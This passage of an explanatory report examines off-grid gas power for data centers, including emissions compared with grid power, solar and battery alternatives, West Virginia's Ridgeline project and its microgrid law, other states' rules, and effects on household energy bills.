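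These figures exclude gas that leaks before it reaches a plant. Ton for ton, unburned methane has more than 80 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the near term. A plant that emits 0.48 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour burns about 0.17 tons of methane. Each 1% of that amount that leaks adds the equivalent of 0.14 tons of carbon dioxide, which raises the near-term climate effect by nearly 30%. Plants in the Permian Basin need less long-distance pipeline, but gas also leaks at wells and processing sites.

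### What the grid would have emitted

A data center on the grid causes emissions too, so the net effect of a private plant depends on the emissions from the grid power it replaces. Newsroom America cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the planned plants could emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, 152 million more than if the same data centers used the grid.

This result depends heavily on the emissions rate assumed for grid power. US power plants generate roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, so they emit about 0.34 tons per megawatt-hour on average. But that average includes nuclear reactors and wind farms that already run as much as they can. A new customer's power has to come from plants that can increase their output, which today usually burn gas or coal, or from new plants built to meet the demand. The table shows how much this assumption changes the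 result for the 20.7 GW now operating or under construction.

| What would have supplied the power | Metric tons per MWh | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| New wind, solar or nuclear plants | 0 | +52 million tons |
| New combined-cycle gas plants | 0.30 | +20 million tons |
| The average US grid today | 0.34 | +15 million tons |
| Existing coal plants running more | about 1.0 | −57 million tons |

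The scenario in the last row is possible in some hours and some regions, but it is unlikely to hold all year in Texas. Luke Metzger, director of the group Environment Texas, told Webb that data centers would be giving up "much cleaner electricity" from a grid with growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries.

All four rows are also based on the assumption that the data center would have opened on the same day with grid power. The companies build private plants because a grid connection would have taken longer. If GW Ranch lets Amazon open five years early, the plant's emissions in those years should be compared with having no data center, so all of them count as additional unless Amazon would have done the same computing somewhere else. The grid comparison applies only from the year when a connection would have arrived.

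### How long the plants will run

A data center that draws a steady gigawatt from simple-cycle turbines causes about 4.2 million metric tons of emissions a year, or 21 million over a five-year wait for a grid connection. If it then switches to the grid and runs the turbines for 100 hours a year as backup, they emit about 50,000 tons a year. If it instead keeps the turbines in full use for another fifteen years, it causes 18 million tons more emissions than it would on today's average grid. That is nearly as much as the turbines emit during the five-year wait, and the extra would be larger if the grid becomes cleaner.

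Amazon describes GW Ranch as "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow", but it has given no date and has not promised to stop burning gas. It may have more reason to continue than Meta does in Ohio. At an assumed gas price of $2 per million Btu, fuel for GW Ranch would cost about $17 per megawatt-hour. Adding the $12 for maintenance assumed for Socrates would bring the running cost to about $29, and few grids sell power that cheaply. This excludes the cost of the turbines, which must be paid whether or not they run.

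Microsoft's 20-year contract supports the same conclusion. Even if it had started when the companies signed, it would last until 2046. A long contract does not require Microsoft to take power every hour, but it gives Chevron's plant a paying customer for two decades.

There is little evidence yet of private turbines becoming backup. The closest case is xAI's first Memphis site, where the company had 35 turbines at its peak, asked to keep 15 permanently and later had a grid connection. However, permission to keep 15 turbines does not show whether they run every day or only in an outage. If Meta's generators at El Paso join the local utility's network after five years, they will keep burning gas for other customers.

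### The climate pledges

Amazon has pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, and Microsoft has said it aims to eliminate its contribution to global warming. Spokespeople for both told Day and Chediak that their goals had not changed. Amazon points to 10 GW of carbon-free projects it has supported in Texas since 2010. At an assumed capacity factor of 30%, those projects produce about 26 terawatt-hours a year, while GW Ranch, running constantly at 5 GW, would produce 44. Amazon also says the carbon-free projects serve its existing data centers, so it cannot fairly credit the same electricity to the new one.

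Amazon can use a gas plant that opens in 2027 without breaking its pledge for 2040. If GW Ranch reached full size in 2031, Amazon would have about nine years before it had to close the plant, capture its carbon or pay to remove an equal amount from the air. Removal at an assumed $100 a ton would cost about $2 billion a year. Microsoft faces a similar problem through at least 2046 because of its contract.

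Who owns the turbines will partly determine how the companies report the emissions. Texas treats the GW Ranch power plant as separate from the data center, and the San Antonio Current notes that Amazon may do the same in its reporting. Companies normally report emissions from equipment they run separately from those of electricity they buy. For purchased electricity, many also publish a lower figure that accounts for renewable power bought elsewhere. That figure could fall even if the turbines in Pecos County burned as much gas as before.

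Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that its cloud business had more demand for computing than its data centers could supply. In 2025 Kent Draper of the data center developer IREN had already told Inside Climate News that large cloud companies would "turn a blind eye to their renewable goals for some period of time". Amazon is also in talks about the 4.5 GW plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Prime Members for a Cleaner Amazon counts eight gas plants being built to serve the company's data centers. That total presumably includes plants on the grid, since Thomas describes GW Ranch as Amazon's first major off-grid investment.

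### Whether solar and batteries could do the job

A developer can always add more batteries to run a data center around the clock, although Inside Climate News reported in 2025 that batteries could not store enough energy to do so. Cost and land are better objections. A rough calculation for a steady load of 1 GW in West Texas shows how much cost and land matter. It assumes that solar panels average 28% of their maximum output over the year and cost $1,200 per kilowatt, that batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, and that investors want a 10% return.

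The cheapest step is to add 1 GW of solar panels to the gas plant and turn the gas down when the sun shines. This cuts fuel use and emissions by 28% without a large battery. Spread over 30 years, the capital cost of the solar power is about $52 per megawatt-hour, while the gas it saves is worth $36 at $4 per million Btu. The net cost is about $33 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, or $70 if gas costs $2 per million Btu.

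Running mostly on solar would take far more equipment. About 4 gigawatts of panels would produce slightly more than the load uses over a year, and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries would carry it through an ordinary night. Together they would cost around $8 billion. The operator would still need the whole gas plant as backup for short winter days and long cloudy spells. If solar met 85% of the demand and the batteries lasted 20 years, the extra cost after fuel savings would be about $615 million a year, or $70 per megawatt-hour. Each ton of emissions avoided would cost around $170.

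That electricity is expensive, but the extra $70 per megawatt-hour is about what Meta appears to pay in Ohio for private gas power over grid power at $80. Over a year, the extra cost is only 5 or 6% of the $10 billion to $12 billion that a one-gigawatt data center earns at cloud rates. Solar wouldn't have to delay the opening either, because a company could start on gas and add panels later.

Land is a more serious obstacle. At about seven acres per megawatt, 4 GW of panels would cover 28,000 acres. Supplying Amazon's 5 GW would take 140,000 acres of panels, more than 17 times the area of GW Ranch. West Texas has that much open land, but assembling it would be a large project in itself. Adding wind turbines, which can generate at night, would reduce the panels and batteries needed.

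Crusoe's small solar and battery site in Sparks, Nevada, is limited evidence that solar and batteries could power an off-grid campus, because it uses the grid as backup. A broader study by the think tank Energy Innovation, cited by Newsroom America, found that renewables and storage could meet rising electricity demand reliably and at lower cost. But renewables are more reliable across a whole grid, where wind in one region can make up for clouds in another, than at a single private site.

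Pacifico's plan for GW Ranch includes up to 750 MW of solar panels and 1.8 GW of batteries, and Amazon says it is exploring both. On the same assumptions, the panels would supply about 4% of a steady 5 GW load and avoid less than a million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The batteries could supply at most 36% of that load, and only for two to four hours if they have the usual storage capacity for their power rating.

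## Ridgeline in West Virginia: state law and electricity bills

Fundamental Data, a company based in Purcellville, Virginia, wants to build a complex called Ridgeline in the mountains of Tucker County, West Virginia. It would have about 3.9 GW of gas generation, 1.3 GW of solar panels and enough data centers to use the power. The company has an air permit for the first gas plant, but it says future users of the power will decide what else to build. Under a state law passed in 2025, such a project can run a private grid outside utility regulation and local zoning. Supporters of laws like this argue that a data center with its own power plant can't raise its neighbors' electricity bills. This argument largely holds for the cost of new power lines, but less so for the prices of gas and turbines.

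### What Fundamental Data plans

The first plant would stand on a reclaimed coal mine less than two miles from the small towns of Thomas and Davis. The company told state officials in May 2026 that the first phase would have about 800 MW of gas power, all of the solar panels, and 14 data center buildings using more than 2 GW, according to Tony (2026) in *DEP questions Fundamental Data site control for Tucker Co. data center-linked project*. A second phase would add 3.1 GW of gas power and more buildings.

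The first phase couldn't run its own data centers at full load. If the panels averaged 20% of their maximum output over the year, a reasonable assumption for West Virginia, they would supply about 260 MW. With the gas plant running constantly, the total would be little more than 1 GW, about half of what the buildings would use at full load. Batteries wouldn't make up the shortfall, because the site would have no surplus energy to charge them. Fundamental Data would need power from the grid or the second phase, or tenants that use far less than the buildings could draw.

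The gas plant's site is 291 acres, but the complex could grow to 10,000, according to NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026). Solar panels would probably take up most of that land. At seven acres per megawatt, 1.3 GW of solar would cover about 9,100 acres. Casey Chapman, who represents the company, would tell NPR only that a full build-out would take "thousands of acres".

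The permitted plant has a capacity of 785 MW and would use its exhaust heat to make steam. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* (2025) gives its maximum fuel use as 5,650 million Btu an hour, or about 7,200 Btu per kilowatt-hour. That is more efficient than a simple-cycle turbine but less efficient than a large combined-cycle plant. Unlike a plant that runs only on gas, Ridgeline could keep running if its gas supply failed, by burning diesel from three tanks of 10 million gallons each. The diesel would last 38 days at full output.

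### An emissions cap that limits running time

A plant of this type needs the strict construction permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of any one pollutant. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Air Quality Permit Notice* (2025) lists Ridgeline's NOx emissions as 99.35 tons a year. At full load on gas, the turbines would emit 30.8 pounds of NOx an hour and reach that cap after about 6,450 hours, or 74% of the year. On diesel alone, they would reach it in less than four months.

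In WCBC Radio's *WV Residents Want Answers On Proposed Data Center in Davis* (2025), Nikki Forrester, a spokesperson for the residents' group Tucker United, objected to the "minor source" classification because a plant that powers data centers would have to run around the clock. The calculation partly supports her objection. The plant could run all year at an average of about 580 MW, which would be normal for a private plant with spare machines, but a developer with 2 GW of data centers to supply has little reason to leave a quarter of its gas capacity idle.

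Meeting the cap also depends on very clean turbines. Their hourly limit works out to about 0.018 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, half the rate in the permit for xAI's permanent plant at Southaven. Outsiders can't compare that limit with the manufacturer's figures because Fundamental Data blacked out the turbine details as trade secrets. The state questioned the redactions in April 2025 but accepted them two weeks later, reasoning that limits on the turbines' combined fuel use, hours and emissions would be enough to enforce the permit. Those limits should make it possible to detect a violation once the plant is running, but they don't show beforehand whether the design can meet the cap.

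If the second phase were as clean as the first, the two together could emit about 670 tons of NOx a year at full output. Regulators would then have good reason to require the strict permit for the whole complex.

### The site-control ruling

Fundamental Data received its permit on August 15, 2025. In its application, the company said it controlled the site through a purchase agreement signed in July 2024. The state's Commerce Department searched county records in 2026 and found that another company, Western Pocahontas Properties, owned the land. In *Ownership or Control Issues Regarding Fundamental Data Air Quality Permit R13-3713* (2026), the law firm Appalachian Mountain Advocates, writing for Tucker United and two conservation groups, asked environmental regulators to investigate and, if the application was wrong, to suspend or revoke the permit.

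Regulators ruled for the company on August 13, 2026. According to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Verification of Site Control and Property Boundary Alignment* (2026), the 291 acres in the agreement matched the site in the application, and the agreement was enough to establish control when the state issued the permit. An applicant doesn't have to own the land, so the Commerce Department's finding didn't contradict the application. But the regulators saw only a redacted copy of the agreement, without the price or the transactional terms. If those terms let either party cancel the sale, the regulators may not know. Their ruling also covers only the gas plant's site, about 3% of the land the full project could need.

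*Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) treats the case as an example of wider gaps in permitting and grid planning. One gap is that no single state review has covered the whole project. The air permit application didn't include a data center or name the final user of the power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department accused Fundamental Data of failing to seek certification for a large data center. The company replied the same day that its data centers were still "conceptual" and that it was developing only the power plant. The department withdrew the accusation on July 1. In a response quoted by Tony, Forrester asked when a project moves "from 'conceptual' to 'real'".

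### What residents object to

Davis and Thomas depend on tourists who come to ski, hike and look at the stars. The Northern Virginia Astronomy Club estimated that Ridgeline's initial footprint could increase the glow in the night sky near Blackwater Falls State Park by 528%, according to NPR. The club expected little change at Spruce Knob, a darker site farther away. Chapman promises "well-designed" lighting but says that safety and security come before dark skies.

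Residents also worry about their health. Tucker United commissioned a report through a Harvard public health laboratory that put the possible health damage at up to $35 million. The state received 1,623 comments on the air permit, most of them against it. The state's engineer visited in April 2025 and expected no problems with noise or the view because the plant would be remote and behind a mound, with the nearest home 1.1 miles away. His assessment covered the gas plant but not thousands of acres of panels and data centers.

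Many objections are about secrecy. The public notice of the permit application mentioned neither a power plant nor a data center, according to Country Roads News' *Plan for Data Center Near Davis and Thomas Raises Alarms*. Chapman answered that the application was public and that it was "way too early to engage the local jurisdictions". But the company had already chosen the turbines and signed a contract for the land, which makes the claim that it was too early less convincing.

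Two appeals failed in August 2026 without a court considering whether the permit was valid. The Intermediate Court of Appeals held that the case against the final permit belonged in the state Supreme Court, which had already refused to accept the filing, as a conservation group explained in the News and Sentinel's *Tucker County data center opponents seek hearing* (2026). The Intermediate Court also dismissed a challenge to the redactions, partly because that dispute concerned the draft permit and became moot once the final permit was issued.

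### Why selling power to a neighbor is regulated

A company that generates electricity for its own use is normally not a utility. If it sells the electricity to someone else, even next door, state law may treat it as a utility. The rule comes from a bargain between states and electric companies. Two sets of power lines on the same street would be wasteful, so most states gave one company the exclusive right to serve an area. In return, that company must serve everyone there at rates that a state commission approves. If another seller took the largest customers, the remaining ones would have to pay more of the cost of the lines.

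Courts have applied the rule to very small sellers. In 2018 North Carolina's Supreme Court upheld a decision that a nonprofit had acted as a public utility by selling a church the power from solar panels on the church's own roof. Iowa's Supreme Court had ruled the other way in 2014, in a case about a solar company and the city of Dubuque. A developer would want to know which view its state takes before building a multibillion-dollar plant.

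The risk of being regulated as a utility is greatest where one company owns the plant and another uses the power, as with VoltaGrid and Oracle in Texas or Williams and Meta in Ohio. If that happened, a commission could review the supplier's prices and perhaps require it to serve others, and the local utility could claim that the sale was illegal.

### West Virginia's law

House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act of 2025, removes this risk for certified projects. A supplier in a certified "microgrid district" can sell electricity to businesses there without the state's Public Service Commission setting its rates. The secretary of commerce certifies these districts. According to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program*, the applicant must show that the district will have a significant positive economic impact and is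 needed to attract at least two businesses. The law separately lets the state certify "high impact" data centers, which need at least 90 MW for their computers.

The law also exempts certified projects from county and town rules, including zoning and land-use rules, building permits, and ordinances on noise, lighting and views. A town near a certified data center couldn't use a lighting ordinance to protect its night sky, for example. Certified projects still need state environmental permits, and certification doesn't change the air permit process.

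A county has little power to stop a data center project it objects to, and it also gives up much of the property tax revenue. Aton (2026) reports in *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan* that half of the revenue goes toward cutting the state income tax. The county with the data center gets 30%, and the other counties share 10%. The rest goes to two state funds, one of which supports the electric grid.

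Ridgeline's status under the law is uncertain. Fundamental Data avoided having to apply for certification, at least for now, by calling its data centers conceptual. But an uncertified project doesn't get the law's protection from local rules or its exemption from utility regulation. If the company builds only a power plant and sells electricity to separate data center owners, it will probably want that exemption.

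State Senate President Randy Smith said he "had a hard time voting for" the law but that killing a governor's bill is hard on a political career, according to Country Roads News' *Power Plant and Data Center Story Archive*. At a meeting of lawmakers in Tucker County in June 2026, Democrats called for changes to the law (News and Sentinel's *Electric Mayhem* (2026)). Two months later, Governor Patrick Morrisey and legislative leaders announced seven principles for data centers, promising to protect electricity customers and water (News and Sentinel's *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles* (2026)).

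In *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*, Johnson (2026) points out that the plan's key principles have no legal force. Residents told her that they were still shut out. In late October, local governments were still demanding oversight while the state went ahead with new projects (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*).

### Other states' laws

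New Hampshire's House Bill 672, also from 2025, is simpler. It exempts off-grid electricity providers from utility regulation as long as their systems stay separate from the public grid. Fisher and Abi-Nader campaign for laws like this. The separation protects other customers from paying for the provider's lines, but the provider can't use the grid as backup or sell surplus power without losing the exemption.

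Utah's Senate Bill 132 lets a company adding at least 100 MW of demand buy electricity from a private supplier instead of the local utility. A private system that stays off the utility's lines is largely free of rate regulation. Joule's planned off-grid campus fits this model. Smaller businesses can't use the law, so the utility keeps most of its existing customers.

Ohio's House Bill 15 now lets a third party own a plant that supplies a business on the same or neighboring property without using the utility's lines. The customer must use at least about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 80 kilowatts, so both Meta and a large supermarket could qualify. The state's siting board still reviews large plants.

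West Virginia's law is unusual because it combines the exemption from utility regulation with such broad limits on local control. A state can allow private electricity sales and still leave zoning to its towns. Texas needed a smaller change because most of the state already has a competitive retail electricity market.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and to cover the cost of delivering the power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The American Public Power Association reports that the generation must be "new or otherwise additive", so taking over an existing plant's output would probably not satisfy the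 pledge. The companies also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for power and infrastructure built for them even if they don't use it, according to MeriTalk.

The pledge is voluntary. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as non-regulatory, and a household whose bill rises can't sue under it. An official quoted in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) said the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". Binding obligations would have to come from the separate rates, because a state commission can enforce a rate it has approved. AEP Ohio already has such a rate, which requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less.

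David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the companies had pledged that new data centers would not raise residential electricity prices. His description goes further than the pledge, because a company can pay for its own plant and lines and still raise the price of gas for everyone. Building an off-grid gas plant is one of the easiest ways to keep the pledge. The pledge doesn't bind Fundamental Data or Anthropic, neither of which was among the seven signers.

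In December 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal sent letters asking seven technology and data center companies about their effect on household electricity costs. The letters mainly concerned data centers supplied by utilities. They were requests for information, so they are not evidence of how private gas plants affect bills.

### Lines and generating capacity

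Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers* argues that off-grid sites don't strain the grid or compete with other customers for its lines. The law firm advises energy companies on such projects, but the argument is sound for a site that never connects to the grid, because the owner pays for the plant and the utility builds nothing that other customers could be charged for.

The savings could be large in PJM's territory, which includes West Virginia. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data center demand added $9.3 billion to the cost of generating capacity for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the territory, although businesses pay part of it. The monitor reached this figure by comparing the actual auction with a simulated one that left out the data centers. An off-grid data center doesn't add to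 demand on the grid, but it reduces the grid's supply if it takes over a plant that used to serve it.

The benefit shrinks if the site later connects to the grid, as the owners of bridge plants intend. The private plant then delays the cost to the grid, and other customers avoid that cost permanently only if the data center pays it.

### Fixed costs shared among fewer customers

A new customer on the grid can also lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of lines that already exist. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in network costs and sales of 20 million megawatt-hours would need to charge $50 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. At that rate, a 500 MW data center running constantly would pay $219 million a year. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year.

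| Data center | New network costs per year | Change in other customers' total bill | Change for one household |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the grid, little new construction | $100 million | −$119 million | −$60 a year |
| On the grid, much new construction | $300 million | +$81 million | +$40 a year |
| Off-grid | none | none | none |

Large customers usually pay less per megawatt-hour than households, which makes both grid cases worse for everyone else. An off-grid plant protects households only if connecting the data center to the grid would have cost more than the data center would have paid. Otherwise, households miss a saving. An off-grid site that was never connected doesn't raise household bills above today's level, but a factory that leaves the grid for a private supplier does, because the utility still has to pay for the lines the factory used.

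Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found evidence for this kind of saving in 2025. Between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. A 10% rise in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The finding is based on actual prices rather than forecasts, but it covers all new demand and years when many grids had capacity to spare, so it is weak evidence about gigawatt data centers on a grid that is short of power.

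### Gas and turbine prices

At the rates Day and Chediak used for their carbon estimate, the gas plants running or under construction at data centers in October 2026 would burn about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day, a little over 2% of US gas production. All the plants on BloombergNEF's list, which total 126 GW, would burn nearly 16 billion cubic feet a day, or about 14%.

How much this would raise the price depends on how quickly producers could drill more wells. If each 1% of extra demand raises a $4 gas price by 2%, the smaller group of plants would add about $0.19 per million Btu, and the full list about $1.15. A household that heats with gas uses roughly 60 million Btu a year. It would also pay more for electricity, since gas plants supply about 40% of US power and often set the market price. The smaller group would add about $17 to $26 a year to such a household's combined gas and electricity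 bills, and the full list $100 to $155.

This is a rough calculation, and most of the increase would occur even if the data centers were on the grid. New combined-cycle plants connected to the grid would burn about 63% as much gas to power them. The other 37% comes from using less efficient machines off-grid. Ridgeline's first plant would waste less than most because it would recover its exhaust heat.

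Private plants also compete with utilities for large turbines, as GW Ranch does, and for the blades used in turbines of every size. If this competition added $500 per kilowatt to the cost of a utility's new combined-cycle plant, the plant's electricity would cost about $7 more per megawatt-hour. A household that got a tenth of its power from the plant would pay about $7 more a year. The rise in turbine prices is well documented, but how much of it off-grid buyers caused is unclear. Data centers on the grid would need new turbines too, though probably fewer, because grid customers share spare turbines, while a private plant needs its own.
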